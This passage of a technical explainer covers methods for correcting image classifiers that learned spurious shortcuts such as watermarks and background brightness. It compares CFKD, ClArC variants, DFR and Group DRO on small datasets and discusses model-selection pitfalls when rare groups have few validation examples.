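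If the model changes its answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" because the watermark has become bolder, the teacher rejects the edit as a false counterfactual. The method then adds the edited picture to the training data with its original label, "not smiling". If the mouth has actually changed into a smile, the method discards the picture. It then retrains the model and can repeat the cycle. In this example, the false counterfactuals add unsmiling faces with bold watermarks, so the method can work even when the original data has none.

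CFKD tracks progress by *feedback accuracy*, the share of edits in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. This measure doesn't require anyone to label the shortcut.

In most experiments the teacher was another network, trained on data without the spurious correlation. This makes large experiments possible but gives the method information that a real project would lack, since anyone with such a network could simply use it. A human teacher also improved the model in a test on the squares, but human teaching can take a lot of work. Four edits for each of 1,000 pictures, the number Delzer and Bender made, would require 4,000 judgements.

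Bender and colleagues also tried a teacher that accepted or rejected edits at random, and the model's performance fell to chance. They conclude that the improvement comes from the teacher's knowledge, not the extra pictures. But the random teacher also added wrongly labelled pictures, which would harm any model. A comparison with ordinary generated variations of the training pictures is more convincing. These raised accuracy on the squares from 51.1% to only 54.9%, compared with 94.5% for CFKD.

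The quality of the counterfactual edits matters just as much. With an older generator, accuracy on the squares stayed at 51.1% because it produced no edits that were useful to the teacher.

### Five repairs on scarce data

In an April 2026 study, Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD with two methods that don't use explanations. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. A group is a combination of class and shortcut, such as smiling faces with a bold watermark. Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Group DRO) trains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with large errors.

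Four of the five datasets had 800 training and 200 validation pictures, and each of the four came in two versions. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of pictures, so the two groups where it didn't match had only eight training and two validation pictures each. In the asymmetric version, only one group was that small. The shortcuts were background brightness for the squares, watermark opacity for smiles, gender for blond hair, and the hospital's colour cast for cancer in tissue samples (Camelyon17). The fifth dataset had 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, whose size naturally correlates with their stage of development.

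The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the four groups on separate test images. All methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
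| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets and raised the average across all nine from 64.7% to 84.1%. RR-ClArC reached 78.9%, P-ClArC 75.2%, Group DRO 71.3% and DFR 68.8%. But these averages can hide poor accuracy on one group. On symmetric Smiling, CFKD's accuracy on the worst group was only 51.2%. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left the average unchanged while accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender couldn't find out why because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the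 edited tissue looked right.

DFR was at a disadvantage because it normally uses data held back from the original training, but here it had to reuse 32 training pictures. The network already classified most of them correctly, so there was little error left to learn from. With 372 follicle images, 81.6% of which the network initially classified correctly, DFR came a close second. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage, since people normally use it to train a network from scratch.

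The study isn't an independent test of CFKD, because both authors worked on the 2025 paper about the method. The two papers report identical CFKD scores for all five setups they share. Delzer and Bender also repaired only one network per dataset, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary with the random seed.

### Group labels from clustered heatmaps

Developers may not know which pictures contain the shortcut, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters heatmaps. They got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and they usually had to outline the clusters by hand because automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels. The table gives the share of pictures assigned to each rare group that belonged there, then the average accuracy with true labels and with SpRAy labels.

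| Dataset | Correct labels in rare groups | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100% and 82% | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 100% | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 20% and 58% | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 82% | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 76% and 63% | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

The labels were nearly perfect for background brightness and much worse for subtler shortcuts. There were no usable labels for gender, a complex feature. Sometimes SpRAy found a shortcut other than the one the researchers had designed. It grouped some tissue samples by a black bar across the picture, and the blond-hair photographs by background colour. A network repaired for the intended shortcut could have switched to one of these, but the researchers had no labels for checking this.

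Wrong labels don't explain all the changes in the table. Almost every label for the squares was right, yet P-ClArC's score fell by 9 points in one version and RR-ClArC's rose by 7 in the other. Differences of that size between methods in the main comparison are therefore weak evidence that one method is better, although CFKD's 15-point lead on the symmetric squares is larger.

### Choosing a model with too few rare cases

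Much of this instability comes from how the researchers chose among repaired models. They picked the settings with the highest average group accuracy on the validation pictures. When a group has only two validation pictures, getting one more right raises that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average of the four groups by 12.5 points.

Trying many settings makes lucky results likely. Suppose every setting produces a model that gets 40% of the rare pictures right. Each model then has a $0.4^4\approx2.6\%$ chance of getting all four rare validation pictures right. The search for P-ClArC covered 13 positions in the network, two classes, two kinds of direction and three ways of summarising activity, or 156 combinations. We would expect about four of them to get all four pictures right by luck.

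In the study, validation with few rare cases sometimes failed to select the best model. For asymmetric Blond, inserting P-ClArC's step after layer 6 worked best on the test pictures, but layer 1 did best on the validation pictures. For symmetric Smiling with SpRAy labels, the search had found an RR-ClArC model that did about as well as the best one with true labels, but the selection rule picked one that scored 57.0%. DFR and Group DRO have fewer settings to search, so a setting is less likely to be selected by luck. When rare cases are this scarce, collecting a few dozen more for validation may help more than trying another repair method.

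### Records for a later retest

A fault can return when someone retrains the model or a clinic resumes its old way of entering data. To allow a retest, the investigator should record the original expectation and the exact attribution that violated it. The record should also include the versions of the data, code and model, the explanation method, its background data and the random seeds. For each changed row, it should list the old value, the new value and the evidence for the change. The investigator should also keep the results of the control runs, and list the hypotheses that failed so that nobody has to test those again.

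The most useful thing to keep is a set of cases in which the suspected signal and the correct answer disagree, such as unsmiling faces with bold watermarks. These cases should stay out of training and tuning. With 100 of them, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 5 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect most serious relapses after retraining.
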